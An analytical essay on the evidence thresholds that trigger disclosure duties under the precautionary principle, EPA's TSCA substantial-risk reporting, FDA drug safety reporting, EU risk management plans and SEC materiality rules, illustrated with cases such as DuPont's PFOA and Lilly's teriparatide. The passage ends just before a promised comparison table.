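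Steel's solution is to require any version of the principle to be consistent, meaning that it must not recommend against its own precaution. Regulators should then choose the cheapest precaution that passes this test. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, Steel would have a regulator first choose a safety target and define harm as missing it, then adopt the least demanding knowledge condition that still keeps the advice consistent.

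The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports the complaint that Sunstein attacks a straw man, because most versions of the principle apply only to severe dangers and the risks of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. The complaint is fair for the Rio and Commission versions, but Sunstein did not invent the strong version. The conference on the seas said that a small amount of doubt should be enough to stop an activity.

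### Whether disclosure duties escape the objection

A disclosure duty does not take a product off the market. If a company has to report a suspected side effect, patients can still take the drug, so the duty does not by itself cause the deaths that a ban might. Sunstein describes an "Information Disclosure" version of the precautionary principle, under which people who expose others to potential risks must tell them what they know. His example is California's Proposition 65, which requires warnings about exposure to carcinogens.

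Sunstein also proposes matching the response to the evidence. Weak evidence might justify only more research, stronger evidence public disclosure, and still stronger evidence controls. A confidential report to a regulator arguably belongs with research, since its main purpose is to help someone find out more. The economist Alan Randall's version of the principle, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, supports this view. For Randall, the more likely a response is to produce new evidence, the less evidence regulators should need before using it.

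Steel's consistency test gives a more exact answer. Suppose a law addresses mass death, and its knowledge condition is a credible scientific suspicion. Filing a confidential report takes staff time, but nobody credibly suspects that it would cause mass death. The reporting duty therefore passes the test, and would still pass if the knowledge condition were much weaker. A ban on a widely used medicine might not pass, because withdrawing the medicine could also cause mass death. Steel's method therefore permits a lower evidence threshold for the report than for the ban.

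Public warnings can fail the test when the harm condition is lower. Sunstein mentions a debate, with conflicting study results, over whether certain antidepressants slightly increase the risk of breast cancer. If a manufacturer had to warn patients about every possible serious injury, some patients would stop taking the drug. Untreated depression can be fatal, so the warning would itself create a possible serious injury. Publication can fail the test even when the law covers only mass death, for instance if a company publishes a method for making a virus more contagious. A legislature can avoid some of these problems by having companies send the full details to a regulator and publish only a summary.

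Sunstein also cites a complaint that blanket labels on genetically modified food give shoppers no information about the risks of any particular product. But mistaken warnings may be easy to withdraw. From 1977, US law required a warning label on foods containing saccharin, an artificial sweetener that had caused bladder tumours in rats. Congress repealed the requirement in 2000, after scientists had concluded that the tumours arose in a way that did not apply to people. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steel examined the saccharin label and other supposed examples of excessive precaution, and found that most of the regulations did little damage and were fairly easy to reverse.

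Sunstein's objection still applies fully to a strong precautionary rule for what the regulator does after receiving a report. Manson objects that Steel's approach could count the same harm two or three times, because cautious scientists would write the assessment, cautious regulators would judge it, and a cautious government would have chosen the rule they used. Repeated caution in a disclosure system could similarly turn a weak suspicion into a ban, unless restriction has its own higher threshold, as it does under TSCA.

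## How chemical companies must report suspected hazards

TSCA's duty to report substantial risks took effect on 1 January 1977. EPA settled most of what the duty means in March 1978, after reading more than 100 written comments from companies, unions, environmental groups and government agencies. It has since revised the details, most fully in guidance in the Federal Register (2003), but the basic test has not changed.

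### Who must report, and when

Laboratory or factory staff usually see warning signs before senior managers do. EPA therefore applied the duty to companies and also to individual employees who are able to appreciate what the information means. Companies objected that this would set staff against employers and produce reports from people who had only part of the information.

EPA kept the individual duty but gave employees a simpler way to meet it. If a company has a suitable internal procedure and has publicised it, an employee need only tell the designated official. The company must then tell the employee in writing whether it reported the information to EPA. If it did not, it must also tell the employee that they have a legal right to go to EPA directly. Without such a procedure, employees remain responsible until EPA has the information. The officials in charge of reporting are personally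 liable in either case.

The written reply is a useful safeguard because a company that decides not to report a suspected hazard must state that decision to someone who understands the evidence.

EPA's 1977 draft would also have covered information that a company did not have but could get by asking. Importers worried about this because they often cannot see their suppliers' data. EPA dropped this provision, but a company still has to report what a prudent person in its position could reasonably be expected to know.

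Commenters thought EPA's draft deadline of 15 calendar days was too short to allow for corporate review, postage and holidays. EPA changed it to 15 working days and said companies should speed up their procedures to meet it. In 2003 EPA extended the deadline to 30 calendar days, saying its experience with the reports showed that the extra time would do no harm. Federal paperwork rules also normally require agencies to allow at least 30 days for a written response.

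### What counts as a substantial risk

EPA defines a substantial risk as one of "considerable concern" because of how serious the effect is and how likely it is to occur. It weighs these two factors differently for different effects. For cancer, birth defects, mutations, death and prolonged incapacity, the chemical's presence in commerce is enough evidence of exposure. For less serious effects, there must also be potential for significant exposure. For example, a chemical that builds up in fish to more than 5,000 times its concentration in the water is reportable only if exposure could be widespread and the chemical does some non-trivial harm.

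This resembles the c/b rule, in which a larger possible loss lowers the probability needed to justify acting. But EPA itself weighed loss against probability for each type of effect, so a company does not have to estimate how likely its product is to cause cancer.

A company also cannot withhold an animal result because it doubts that rats are a good guide to people. According to EPA's *Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(e)*, a Q&A page last updated in July 2025, the decision to report should not depend on how relevant the finding is to human risk. Companies must report even benign tumours if they are significantly more common in treated animals than in untreated ones. Researchers often discover such an increase when they kill and examine some of the animals partway through a long study, so the duty can apply well before the study ends.

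A single human case can also be enough to require a report. Commenters on the 1977 draft pointed out that chemical workers, like other people, can develop cancer for unknown reasons. EPA responded by requiring evidence that strongly implicates one chemical or a few.

Companies raised two objections to the draft's threshold. Some said that information that "may suggest" a risk could require months or years of further study, far longer than the deadline allowed. Others wanted the duty to begin only when a company had concluded that the risk was substantial. EPA accepted the first objection but rejected the second. In its 1991 guide, it described the necessary evidence as a "plausible link" between a serious effect and one or a few chemicals.

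Predictions from computer models are not reportable by themselves, although they can help a company interpret measurements. EPA also excludes results that merely duplicate a well-established effect. But a result is new information if it shows a serious effect at a lower dose than before or confirms an effect that scientists had only suspected.

EPA has made parts of the test more precise by using numbers. Contamination at or below an official safety level, such as the limit for a substance in drinking water, is generally not reportable. The cut-offs for lethal doses have also moved since 1991:

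| Dose that kills half the animals, by mouth | 1991 guide | Current guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 mg/kg | Report regardless of exposure | Report regardless of exposure |
| 5 to 50 mg/kg | Report if exposure is real or reasonably expected | Report regardless of exposure |
| 50 to 500 mg/kg | Consider exposure and other information | Consider exposure |
| Above 500 mg/kg | Consider exposure and other information | Not reportable |

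Under the current cut-offs, a company would have to report the 40 mg/kg result that the Chemical Manufacturers Association raised with EPA, without any presumption about exposure. EPA has made the duty stricter for highly toxic chemicals and clearer for the least toxic ones, although the words "reasonably supports" have not changed.

### What happens to a report

EPA staff screen each report soon after it arrives. According to EPA's *Supporting Statement for an Information Collection Request (ICR)*, written for the programme's 2026 renewal, this screening is not a risk assessment. Staff do not consider other toxicity data on the chemical or how people are exposed to it. They select some cases for closer study and refer others to agencies that can act on them, for instance by revising workplace exposure limits. EPA also uses the reports to decide which chemicals need further testing.

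Some companies respond to a finding before any regulator does. Many have told EPA that they warned workers and customers, changed a label, modified a manufacturing process or stopped making the chemical as a result. EPA does not say how often companies take such steps, and those that do have an obvious reason to mention them.

In the early years, EPA received fewer than 100 initial notices a year. From 2022 to 2024 it received an average of 552 a year, from only about 35 companies. EPA says nearly all reports come from large and medium-sized companies, mainly because they can afford toxicity tests.

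EPA now estimates that a report takes a company about 50 hours, up from its 2003 estimate of 27, and costs the company $5,081. EPA staff spend about seven hours on each report. Together, companies and EPA spend roughly $3.3 million a year on the reports, not counting the cost of the tests or of any action that follows. US agencies commonly value preventing one death at $10 million or more, so on these figures the reports would break even if they prevented one death every three years, though it is unknown whether they do.

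EPA can also use the reports to check its earlier judgements. From 2004 to 2016, it compared each year's reports with its past reviews of new chemicals to see whether reviewers had correctly identified the hazards that companies later found. The American Chemistry Council (formerly the Chemical Manufacturers Association) has asked for an annual review of this kind. EPA said in its *Response to Comment for TSCA Section 8(e) Information Collection Request (ICR) Renewal* that it intended to resume the practice and would consider publishing summaries.

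### One animal study and three thresholds

EPA's 1991 guide includes another rat study submitted by the Chemical Manufacturers Association. Researchers gave groups of rats a single oral dose of 50, 200, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 mg/kg. All the rats given 2,000 mg/kg died. Those given 1,000 mg/kg had convulsions, and those given 200 or 500 mg/kg were lethargic, salivated and lost coordination. The rats given 50 mg/kg showed no effects.

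EPA concluded that the company should report the study immediately because the chemical had affected the nervous system at perhaps a tenth to a quarter of the lethal dose. The lethal dose was too high to require a report by itself. Exposure hardly mattered for effects this serious. EPA's conclusion assumed that the chemical had affected a significant number of rats, and that those on the lower doses were not dying at the time, because convulsions in dying animals might have been a sign of general collapse. Lethargy and salivation alone would not normally have been enough to require a report.

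Under TSCA's original approach, EPA has to find that a chemical "may present an unreasonable risk" before ordering further tests. In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA* (1988), a case about testing 2-ethylhexanoic acid, the association argued that EPA had to show that an unreasonable risk was more likely than not. The court disagreed and upheld the testing requirement. It held that EPA needed a more-than-theoretical basis for suspecting that people were exposed to the chemical and that it was toxic enough at that exposure to pose an unreasonable risk. EPA could infer exposure from the circumstances without measuring it directly.

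The association's standard would have been hard to meet in the cases where tests are most useful, because EPA has less need to order a study when it can already show that a chemical is probably dangerous.

The convulsing rats do not meet the court's standard by themselves. A dose of 200 mg/kg is equivalent to a 70-kilogram adult swallowing 14 grams at once, which is unlikely to happen at work. But suppose that workers absorb 70 milligrams a day through their skin, or 1 mg/kg. That is a fiftieth of the dose that had no visible effect on the rats, but toxicologists often want a margin of about 100, with a factor of ten for differences between animals and people and another ten for differences among people. The single-dose study also doesn't show the effects of absorbing the chemical every day for years. EPA would then have a reasonable case for ordering a 90-day study.

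To restrict a chemical, EPA must find that it "presents" an unreasonable risk. If the 90-day study found nerve damage at 10 mg/kg a day and none at 5, the dose without damage would be only five times the workers' exposure. EPA could probably justify requiring gloves or ventilation, though not necessarily a ban. If the rats were healthy even at 500 mg/kg a day, that dose would be 500 times the workers' exposure, and EPA would have little reason to act on this effect.

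| Evidence in the invented continuation | Report? | Order tests? | Restrict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-dose study; sealed equipment prevents exposure | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Single-dose study; workers absorb 1 mg/kg a day | Yes | Probably | No |
| The same exposure; 90-day study finds damage at 10 mg/kg a day and none at 5 | Yes | Already done | Probably |
| The same exposure; 90-day study finds no damage at 500 mg/kg a day | First study already reported | Already done | No |

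The company has to report the first study before anyone knows which of the last two rows will turn out to be true.

The highest of these thresholds was very hard to meet. EPA banned most uses of asbestos in 1989, but a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban two years later, even though asbestos is a known human carcinogen. At the time, TSCA required EPA to use the least burdensome restriction that would deal with the risk, and the court held that EPA had not shown that a ban was the only adequate option.

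Congress removed that requirement in 2016 and told EPA to decide whether a risk is unreasonable without considering costs. EPA now considers costs only when it chooses a restriction. Costs therefore no longer distinguish an "unreasonable" risk from a "substantial" one. A restriction still requires a full evaluation of hazard and exposure, while a report does not.

The 2016 amendments also let EPA order tests needed for such an evaluation without first finding that the chemical may present an unreasonable risk. This power is of little use if EPA rarely uses it, and Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes further test orders as unlikely for the time being. The threshold for restriction may also change again. Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* describes a draft House bill, released in January 2026, that would give EPA more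 explicit directions on evaluating and managing the risks of existing chemicals.

### The 1991 audit

Almost all of EPA's early enforcement cases under section 8(e) were about animal studies that companies had submitted late. In February 1991, EPA invited companies to search their files and submit anything they should already have reported. It set the penalties in advance and capped each company's total. A company could therefore calculate its penalty for coming forward, which might be far lower than the penalty under ordinary enforcement.

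EPA reached settlements with 123 companies. Its published totals do not separate the audit's reports from ordinary ones, but they allow a rough estimate. EPA had received a little over 1,250 initial notices by mid-1991 and 25,222 by December 2025, a difference of nearly 24,000. If ordinary reports had arrived at the recent rate of 552 a year throughout, they would account for about 19,000, leaving about 5,000 from the audit. The audit probably produced more than that, because companies were sending far fewer reports when it began.

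Companies probably did not report most of what they should have in the first 14 years. Some may have withheld information deliberately, but companies could also reasonably disagree about what "substantial" meant. EPA published its 1991 guide, with its worked examples of rat studies, partly to help participants decide what to submit.

The audit's second phase was meant to cover chemicals that companies had found in soil, water and air. Companies considering whether to take part asked what kinds of contamination they should have reported, and EPA decided that its 1978 guidance was not clear enough. It suspended that part of the guidance in June 1991 and proposed new versions in 1993 and 1995. By then the criteria had changed so much that EPA agreed to apply them only to future information. It cancelled the second phase and ended the audit in May 1996.

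The vague guidance thus protected companies that had not reported contamination, whether or not they had acted in good faith. Toxicity studies were easier to handle because EPA could specify which results in which animals counted. Even in 2025, the chemical company 3M complained that deciding whether contamination was reportable required judgements "upon which reasonable minds can differ".

### DuPont and PFOA

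In 1981, DuPont found PFOA in the blood of pregnant workers at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia, where it used the chemical. It also found PFOA in local drinking water in the 1980s. EPA did not learn of the blood results until 2001, when a lawyer for residents suing the company gave them to the agency.

EPA filed a complaint against DuPont in 2004. In December 2005 the company agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend another $6.25 million on environmental projects. EPA described the penalty as the largest civil administrative penalty it had obtained under any federal environmental law. It covered several alleged violations, but even if all of it had been for the 1981 results, it would have come to about $500,000 for each year DuPont did not report them.

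The threshold was probably low enough to cover the 1981 results. DuPont was expected to argue that they merely confirmed earlier animal data, but EPA's guidance treats a result as confirmation only if it matches what is already known on points such as species and dose, so a first measurement in people would not count as confirming a rat study. The larger problem was that EPA had no way of knowing the results existed. They came out through a lawsuit that neither EPA nor DuPont had planned.

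A company that thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of being caught would treat a $10 million penalty as an expected cost of about $1 million, which may be much less than it expects to lose by alarming its customers. Lowering the evidence threshold would not change that calculation, but larger penalties, inspections of company files and protection for employees who report hazards directly could.

### Tests without animals

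EPA is revising guidance that it wrote mainly with animal studies in mind. Regulators and companies increasingly use what EPA calls new approach methodologies, which include computer models and tests on cells. Beveridge & Diamond reported in 2026 that EPA had added 13 such methods to its list of methods for reducing and eliminating animal testing. 3M asked EPA to explain whether and how companies should evaluate results from these methods when deciding what to report.

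EPA replied that it would consider the question as it updated its guidance and combined the scattered documents into one. It aimed to publish a draft for comment in 2026. It did not agree to 3M's request for binding regulations. Lawyers told Bloomberg Law that the renewal of the reporting programme was a chance to clear up current ambiguities (*EPA to Revise Guidance on Chemical Risk Reports Companies Submit*, 2026).

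Under EPA's existing guidance, companies usually don't have to report a positive cell test or a model's prediction on its own. If they replace rat studies with cell tests and the guidance doesn't change, EPA could receive fewer reports even though the chemicals are just as dangerous. EPA could address this by listing validated cell tests whose results companies must report, with cut-offs like those it already uses for lethal doses. But it would first need to know how well each test predicts harm in animals or people, and newer methods have a shorter track record.

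## How drug companies must report suspected risks

Unlike chemical companies, drug companies may have to report a positive cell test even without other evidence. They must tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 15 days of concluding that the result suggests a significant risk to people taking the drug in a trial. The FDA's other reporting thresholds change as a drug moves from laboratory testing to sale, as the history of one osteoporosis treatment shows.

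In 1998 Eli Lilly was testing teriparatide, a daily injection that builds bone, in women with osteoporosis when it learned that rats injected with the drug for most of their lives had developed osteosarcoma, a bone cancer. Lilly stopped its trials early, although none of the women had developed the cancer. FDA approved teriparatide in 2002 with a prominent cancer warning and removed the warning in 2020. Some of the rules have changed since 1998, but the case is just as useful for examining the current ones.

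### Findings in animals and cells

Before a company gives an unapproved drug to people in the US, it must file an investigational new drug application (IND), which includes its animal results so far. From then on, the *IND safety reporting* section of the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR 312.32) requires the company to tell FDA and every doctor running a trial of the drug about any animal or laboratory finding, whether from its own studies or someone else's, that suggests "a significant risk in humans exposed to the drug". Its examples are cancer, genetic mutations, birth defects, and serious organ damage at or near the exposure expected in people.

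The rat tumours would clearly qualify, even though they appeared at exposures between 3 and 60 times a patient's. That gap might have mattered for organ damage, but the cancer example has no dose limit. A similar duty already existed in 1998, but only for animal tests. FDA added tests on cells and other laboratory materials when it rewrote the rule in *Investigational New Drug Safety Reporting Requirements for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2010).

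FDA also told companies that a significant risk is ordinarily one that leads them to make a safety-related change to the trial, the consent form or the investigator brochure, which gives trial doctors the company's information about the drug. This test is a little circular, because a company that decides against any such change has more or less decided that it has no significant risk to report.

Unlike a chemical company under TSCA, a drug company must decide whether tumours in rats suggest a significant risk in humans before it reports them. FDA said this in reply to commenters who pointed out that some tumours arise only in particular species. But the company need not wait for the final study report, and FDA would not expect it to repeat a long cancer study before reporting. FDA can probably accept this higher threshold because it has already seen the company's earlier animal studies, and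 because people in a trial take a known dose under medical supervision.

Companies worried most about having to report cell tests. Many of these tests are exploratory, and scientists often cannot interpret them until they have animal or human results. Some commenters warned that a duty to report them might discourage companies from running tests that could replace animal studies. FDA kept cell tests in the rule, with the same reporting threshold as animal tests. FDA's later draft guide for companies, *Sponsor Responsibilities* (2021), added that a finding may be "too preliminary to interpret" without replication or further work.

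No reporting threshold, however low, helps when tests show no sign of harm. In 2006, six healthy volunteers in London suffered organ failure soon after receiving TGN1412, an experimental antibody. Monkeys had tolerated a dose 500 times higher.

### When an illness counts as a suspected reaction

People in trials fall ill for many reasons, especially if they are old or already sick. The FDA calls any such illness an adverse event, whether or not it is related to the drug. The company must send a rapid report only if the event is serious, is missing from the investigator brochure, and is a "suspected adverse reaction", meaning there is a "reasonable possibility" that the drug caused it. The Code of Federal Regulations defines a reasonable possibility as "evidence to suggest a causal relationship".

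A single case can be enough to require a report if the illness is rare and doctors know that drugs often cause it. Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe blistering of the skin, is one example. The company would normally look up what the patient had taken and would not report the case if it was a placebo.

Drugs seldom cause tendon ruptures, but ruptures are also rare in most trial populations, so one or more cases can be enough to require a report. FDA considers a single case persuasive if, for instance, the problem began soon after the patient took the drug or came back when the patient took it again. Otherwise, the company will often need more than one case.

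A single case of a common illness is hardly evidence against a drug. Some patients in any large trial of older people will have heart attacks, for example, whether or not they take the drug. The company must report heart attacks if they are more frequent among patients on the drug than in a control group, which can come from the same trial or from past data.

A single osteosarcoma in a woman taking teriparatide could well have met the test. Only about three older adults in a million develop the disease each year, and the rat results would have supported a link. The case would also have counted as unexpected, because FDA treats a reaction as expected only once the company's brochure lists it as seen with that particular drug. A harm predicted from animals or from similar drugs is therefore still reportable when it first happens to a person.

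A company must report within 15 calendar days of determining that the information qualifies. If an unexpected reaction is fatal or life-threatening, the company must report it within 7 days of first learning of it. For a finding from an animal study, the 15 days begin when the company decides that the finding suggests a significant risk. A slow decision therefore postpones the deadline, although companies must review all safety information promptly.

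Drug companies have less need for a disclaimer like the one in DuPont's cover letter, because the rule itself allows a company to deny that its report is an admission that the drug caused harm.

### Too many reports

In 2003 FDA proposed a much lower threshold. Companies would have had to report a serious, unexpected event whenever a link to the drug "cannot be ruled out". Nearly all the comments on this definition opposed it. Companies and others objected that nobody can completely rule out a link, so companies would have to report almost every serious, unexpected event, and real warnings would be harder to find.

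They also expected mass reporting to damage the trials. In a blinded trial, patients and doctors do not know who is taking the drug, so their expectations cannot influence the results. A company usually has to break the blind for a patient whose case it reports, so mass reporting would have revealed who was taking the drug in much of the trial. One commenter feared that companies would keep very sick patients out of trials to avoid this. Three comments supported the proposal as a cautious approach, but FDA abandoned it, much as EPA had dropped "may suggest" in 1978.

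FDA said in 2010 that companies were sending too many reports under the existing "reasonable possibility" test. According to the agency, they often sent urgent reports of serious events that the patient's disease could explain, even with little reason to suspect the drug, and these reports could delay the discovery of a real danger. FDA therefore kept the threshold but defined it and added the examples of sufficient evidence. It also told companies not to send individual reports of the outcomes that a trial was designed to measure, such as deaths in a trial of whether a drug prolongs life, unless there was evidence that the drug had caused them.

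The new rule did not solve the problem. *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative* (Jarow et al., 2016), a study by FDA staff, examined reports to the agency's office for cancer and blood diseases. The office received an average of 17,686 rapid reports a year from 2006 to 2014, or about 70 every working day. The number of reports per IND seemed to rise slightly after the rule came out. The researchers audited 160 randomly chosen reports from 2015 and judged only 22 (14 per cent) informative.

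Just over half of the reports described reactions that companies had already listed as expected, according to Mezher (2016), in *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say*. Only 38 reports met all three criteria, and 16 of those described events that doctors would expect in such patients anyway, leaving 22.

A random sample of 160 is small but large enough to show that most reports were uninformative. Allowing for sampling error, the true share of informative reports was probably between about 9 and 20 per cent. The result may not apply to other fields, because cancer patients often become seriously ill whatever they take. The audit also covered only one year, so it cannot show whether reports were better or worse before 2010.

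Jarow and colleagues blamed differences between countries' rules, fear of liability, and unclear thresholds for reporting pooled results. For example, FDA lets the company judge cause, while the international guideline recommends a report if either the company or the trial doctor suspects the drug. A company running one trial in many countries may find it simplest to send everything to everyone.

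### Judging pooled data instead of single cases

A doctor who sees one heart attack cannot tell whether the drug caused it, and neither can an FDA reviewer who reads the doctor's report. The 2010 rule therefore requires companies to compare groups of patients when single cases are uninformative. In December 2015, FDA issued draft guidance with more detailed advice, including the use of a committee to assess safety data from across a company's trials. The reports that Jarow's team audited were also from 2015, when companies had little or no time to follow this advice, so their poor quality is not evidence against it.

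Under one approach in the 2021 draft, the company lists the illnesses it anticipates and predicts how common they will be. Suppose that in a hypothetical trial, 1,000 older people take a drug and 1,000 take a placebo, and the company predicts a total of 40 heart attacks. Its reviewers count the heart attacks without knowing who took the drug. If the total is well above the prediction, say 60, a separate team can find out who took the drug and compare the two groups. A split of 31 to 29 would suggest that the company's prediction was too low. If 40 of the 60 were in the drug group, the company would probably have to report, because at least that many would occur in the drug group by chance less than 1% of the time.

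The comparison is much weaker in a small trial. If four of six heart attacks are in the drug group, the drug again appears to double the risk, but even if it had no effect, chance would produce a split at least that unfavourable to the drug about a third of the time. Comparing many illnesses also raises the chance of a false alarm, even in a large trial. With 50 unrelated illnesses and a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm for each, the chance of at least one is about 40 per cent.

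FDA wants companies to weigh other evidence alongside statistics, and not to wait for a statistically significant difference when that evidence points to the drug. Companies should consider whether higher doses do more harm, whether several trials agree, and whether animal studies or the drug's chemistry suggest a mechanism. The Supreme Court also refused to make statistical significance decisive in *Matrixx v. Siracusano*, a case about what a drug company must tell investors. If FDA later disagrees with a decision not to report, it will look mainly at how carefully the company reasoned, though careful reasoning may not protect the company from lawsuits by patients.

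FDA finalised the guide as *Sponsor Responsibilities* (2025), ten years after the first draft on pooled data. Eglovitch (2025), in *FDA finalizes safety reporting guidances for sponsors and investigators*, reports that FDA changed the recommended methods to reduce the need to break the blind and added advice for small programmes and rare diseases. The three criteria for an individual report did not change. The guide explains a binding rule but is not itself binding.

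### After approval

Once a drug is on sale, the threshold for reporting a single case falls. Under 21 CFR 314.80, the company must report to FDA within 15 days any serious event that is not on the drug's label, even if it does not think the drug caused the event. Most of these cases come from doctors and patients who choose to report them. The company has no control group and often knows little about the patient, so it cannot easily judge the cause. If the event occurs in a study after approval, the "reasonable possibility" test applies again.

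The thresholds for the drug's label are higher, and stronger statements need more evidence. To list an illness as an adverse reaction, the company needs "some basis to believe" that the drug causes it. Under 21 CFR 201.57, it must add a warning about a clinically significant hazard as soon as there is "reasonable evidence of a causal association", even without definite proof. A statement that a group of patients should never take the drug must be based on known hazards, not theoretical ones.

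The most serious warnings appear in a black box at the top of a drug's label. FDA ordinarily bases these warnings on human data, but when there are none, the regulation allows it to use evidence of serious harm in animals. For example, FDA based teriparatide's boxed warning on harm found in rats.

Lilly's main trial could not have shown whether teriparatide causes osteosarcoma. About 1,100 women took the drug for around a year and a half. At the normal rate of osteosarcoma, the chance of even one case among them was about one in 200. Even if teriparatide had multiplied the risk by ten, the chance of seeing no cases would still have been 95 per cent.

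After approval, researchers monitored cases of osteosarcoma in US adults for 15 years and found no sign that teriparatide had made the disease more common. FDA then removed the boxed warning. In the trial, the drug had cut the number of women with new spinal fractures by about two thirds, so the warning may have done real harm if it put patients off, though nobody knows how many it did. But in 2002 neither Lilly nor FDA could have known that the rat results were a poor guide to the risk in people, and the warning left patients and doctors free to choose the drug.

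Lilly agreed to the monitoring, but since 2007 FDA has also been able to order studies after approval. It can do so to assess a known serious risk, follow up signs of one, or look for an unexpected one when available data indicate it might exist. Those data can come from chemically related drugs. FDA must first find that case reports and its own surveillance would not be enough. The threshold for ordering a study is probably close to the one for a TSCA testing order.

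### Potential risks and missing information in the EU

Companies applying to sell a new medicine in the EU must submit a risk management plan, whether or not they suspect any danger. The plan separates "important identified risks", for which there is good evidence that the medicine is the cause, from "important potential risks", for which there is some scientific reason to suspect the medicine but not enough to conclude that it is the cause. A risk is important if it could change the balance between the medicine's benefits and harms. A harm seen in animals but not in people can be listed as a potential risk.

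The company must also list missing information, such as the effects of long-term use or of use in pregnancy, even if it has no evidence of danger. A company that has not studied pregnant women would have nothing to report under a knowledge trigger, but in the EU it must disclose that it lacks the data, and regulators can ask how it plans to get them.

The first EU risk management plan for the Pfizer-BioNTech covid vaccine, from December 2020, listed one important potential risk, that vaccination might make a later infection worse. Nobody had seen this happen with the vaccine. The suspicion came from animal studies of vaccines against related viruses, and from the 1960s, when a vaccine against a different respiratory virus made some children's infections more severe. The plan did not list myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, which European regulators recognised as a very rare side effect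 in 2021 after cases in vaccinated people. It did record that long-term safety data were missing.

### What these thresholds depend on

Each kind of evidence is useful only because somebody already knows something else:

| Evidence | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| One case of a rare illness that drugs often cause | Past cases that show the link with drugs |
| A few cases of an otherwise rare illness | A known background rate |
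| More cases on the drug than in a control group | A fair comparison and enough cases |
| A finding in animals or cells | Experience of how well the test predicts harm in people |
| Missing information | A record of which patients and uses the company has studied |

In trials for rare diseases, every patient may receive the drug, and there may be little outside data on how the disease progresses without it. FDA calls these settings "especially challenging" and tells companies to use their judgement, perhaps after discussing the case with the agency. A harm that takes decades to appear is also hard to find in a trial that lasts two years, even with a perfect control group.

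Most of the system is also designed for harm that occurs one patient at a time. If a drug causes liver failure in a volunteer, the company can stop the trial before thousands of others take the drug. A company would have to rely on laboratory findings and honest lists of what it had not yet studied if the first case could itself be a disaster.

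## How public companies must report uncertain losses

A publicly traded drug company may also have to tell investors about a suspected side effect. The test in US securities law is whether the information would matter to someone deciding whether to buy or sell the shares. A company may therefore have to disclose a harm that nobody has suffered, even if the evidence is too weak for a scientist to draw a conclusion. But a danger to the public counts under this test only to the extent it could cost shareholders money.

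### Materiality and uncertain events

Lawyers call this test materiality. The Supreme Court defined it in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a case about what a company had to tell shareholders before they voted on a takeover. An omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. A lower court had included any fact that a shareholder "might" consider important. The Supreme Court feared that under this broader standard, managers worried about lawsuits would bury shareholders in trivial information. Critics of EPA's 1977 draft similarly expected it to produce too many premature chemical reports.

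Proskauer's *Supreme Court Rejects Bright Lines Materiality Test* quotes another version of the test, in which the fact must have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available. A fact that investors already know is therefore unlikely to be material, however alarming it is.

Neither version explains how to treat an event that may never happen. The federal appeals court in New York faced that problem in *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur* (1968). In November 1963 the company had drilled a hole in Ontario and found remarkable amounts of copper and zinc. One hole could not prove that there was a mine worth digging, but several insiders bought shares before the company announced a major discovery the following April. The court held that the drilling result was material. In a passage reproduced by Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, it explained that materiality depends on weighing how likely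 an event seems against how much it would matter to the company as a whole. It also treated the insiders' purchases as a sign of how important the result was. Similarly, if a company quietly bought extra insurance after a bad safety test, the purchase might show that it considered the test result important.

The U.S. Supreme Court took the same approach to merger talks in *Basic, Inc. v. Levinson* (1988). Basic spent about two years in talks with Combustion Engineering before they agreed to merge in December 1978, and it publicly denied the talks three times. Shareholders who had sold their shares in the meantime sued. Some courts had treated merger talks as immaterial until the two sides agreed on price and structure. The Supreme Court rejected that rule, although it would have been easy to apply. It also rejected the argument that denying an insignificant fact makes it material. Being bought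 is about the most important event a small company can go through, so talks can become material while a deal is still fairly unlikely.

NYU Law's *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* describes the test as probability multiplied by magnitude, which would make it closely related to the c/b rule. The Court did not say how large the product has to be.

### A likely small loss and an unlikely ruinous one

Suppose a company's shares are worth $10 billion in total and it earns $500 million a year. It faces two risks this year:

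| Risk | Probability | Loss to shareholders | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accident that bankrupts the company | 1% | $10 billion | $100 million |
| Defeat in a contract dispute | 40% | $5 million | $2 million |

The accident is 40 times less likely than defeat in the dispute, but its average cost is 50 times higher. A 1 per cent chance of bankruptcy in a year is also well above the long-run default rate for companies with investment-grade credit ratings. Investors would very probably want to know about this risk, and a court could well find it material.

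Losing the dispute would cost only 1 per cent of a year's profit, so the company could normally leave it out. A small loss can still be material for another reason, for example if the dispute revealed that the chief executive had been taking bribes.

### Three written duties

A company must disclose a material fact only if a specific rule requires it to. Three such rules cover uncertain losses, and each is worded differently.

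Item 105 of Regulation S-K, a set of Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) disclosure rules, requires a section on risk factors. The company must discuss the "material factors" that make an investment in it "speculative or risky" and explain how each one affects the company or its shares. The company does not have to give probabilities or describe its evidence. The rule sets no minimum probability of its own, so it can cover very unlikely disasters.

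Item 303 governs the section in which managers explain the company's results. They must disclose known trends or uncertainties that are "reasonably likely" to have a material effect on revenue or income. The SEC considers this a lower standard than "more likely than not". But in 1989 it said that the balancing test from *Basic* does not apply here, so managers can leave out an event that is not reasonably likely to happen, even if it would ruin the company.

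Under the SEC's 1989 guidance, managers who cannot tell whether an event is reasonably likely must assume that it will happen and disclose it, unless a material effect is not reasonably likely. Read literally, this rule would often require companies to disclose a known danger with no track record. But managers can avoid disclosure by concluding that the chance is small, which is hard to disprove for an unprecedented event.

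The third duty comes from an accounting standard, ASC 450, which sorts possible losses into three classes. A loss is "probable" if it is likely to occur, "remote" if the chance is slight, and "reasonably possible" if it falls in between. A company subtracts a probable loss from its profits if it can reasonably estimate the amount. It describes a reasonably possible loss in the notes to its accounts, and it can usually omit a remote one. The standard sets no percentages for these classes. It applies only to losses arising from a situation that already exists, such as a lawsuit or a chemical leak, so a company need not mention a future accident in its accounts even if it considers the accident probable.

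The same risk can therefore be reportable under one rule and not under another. The table applies all three to the $10 billion company:

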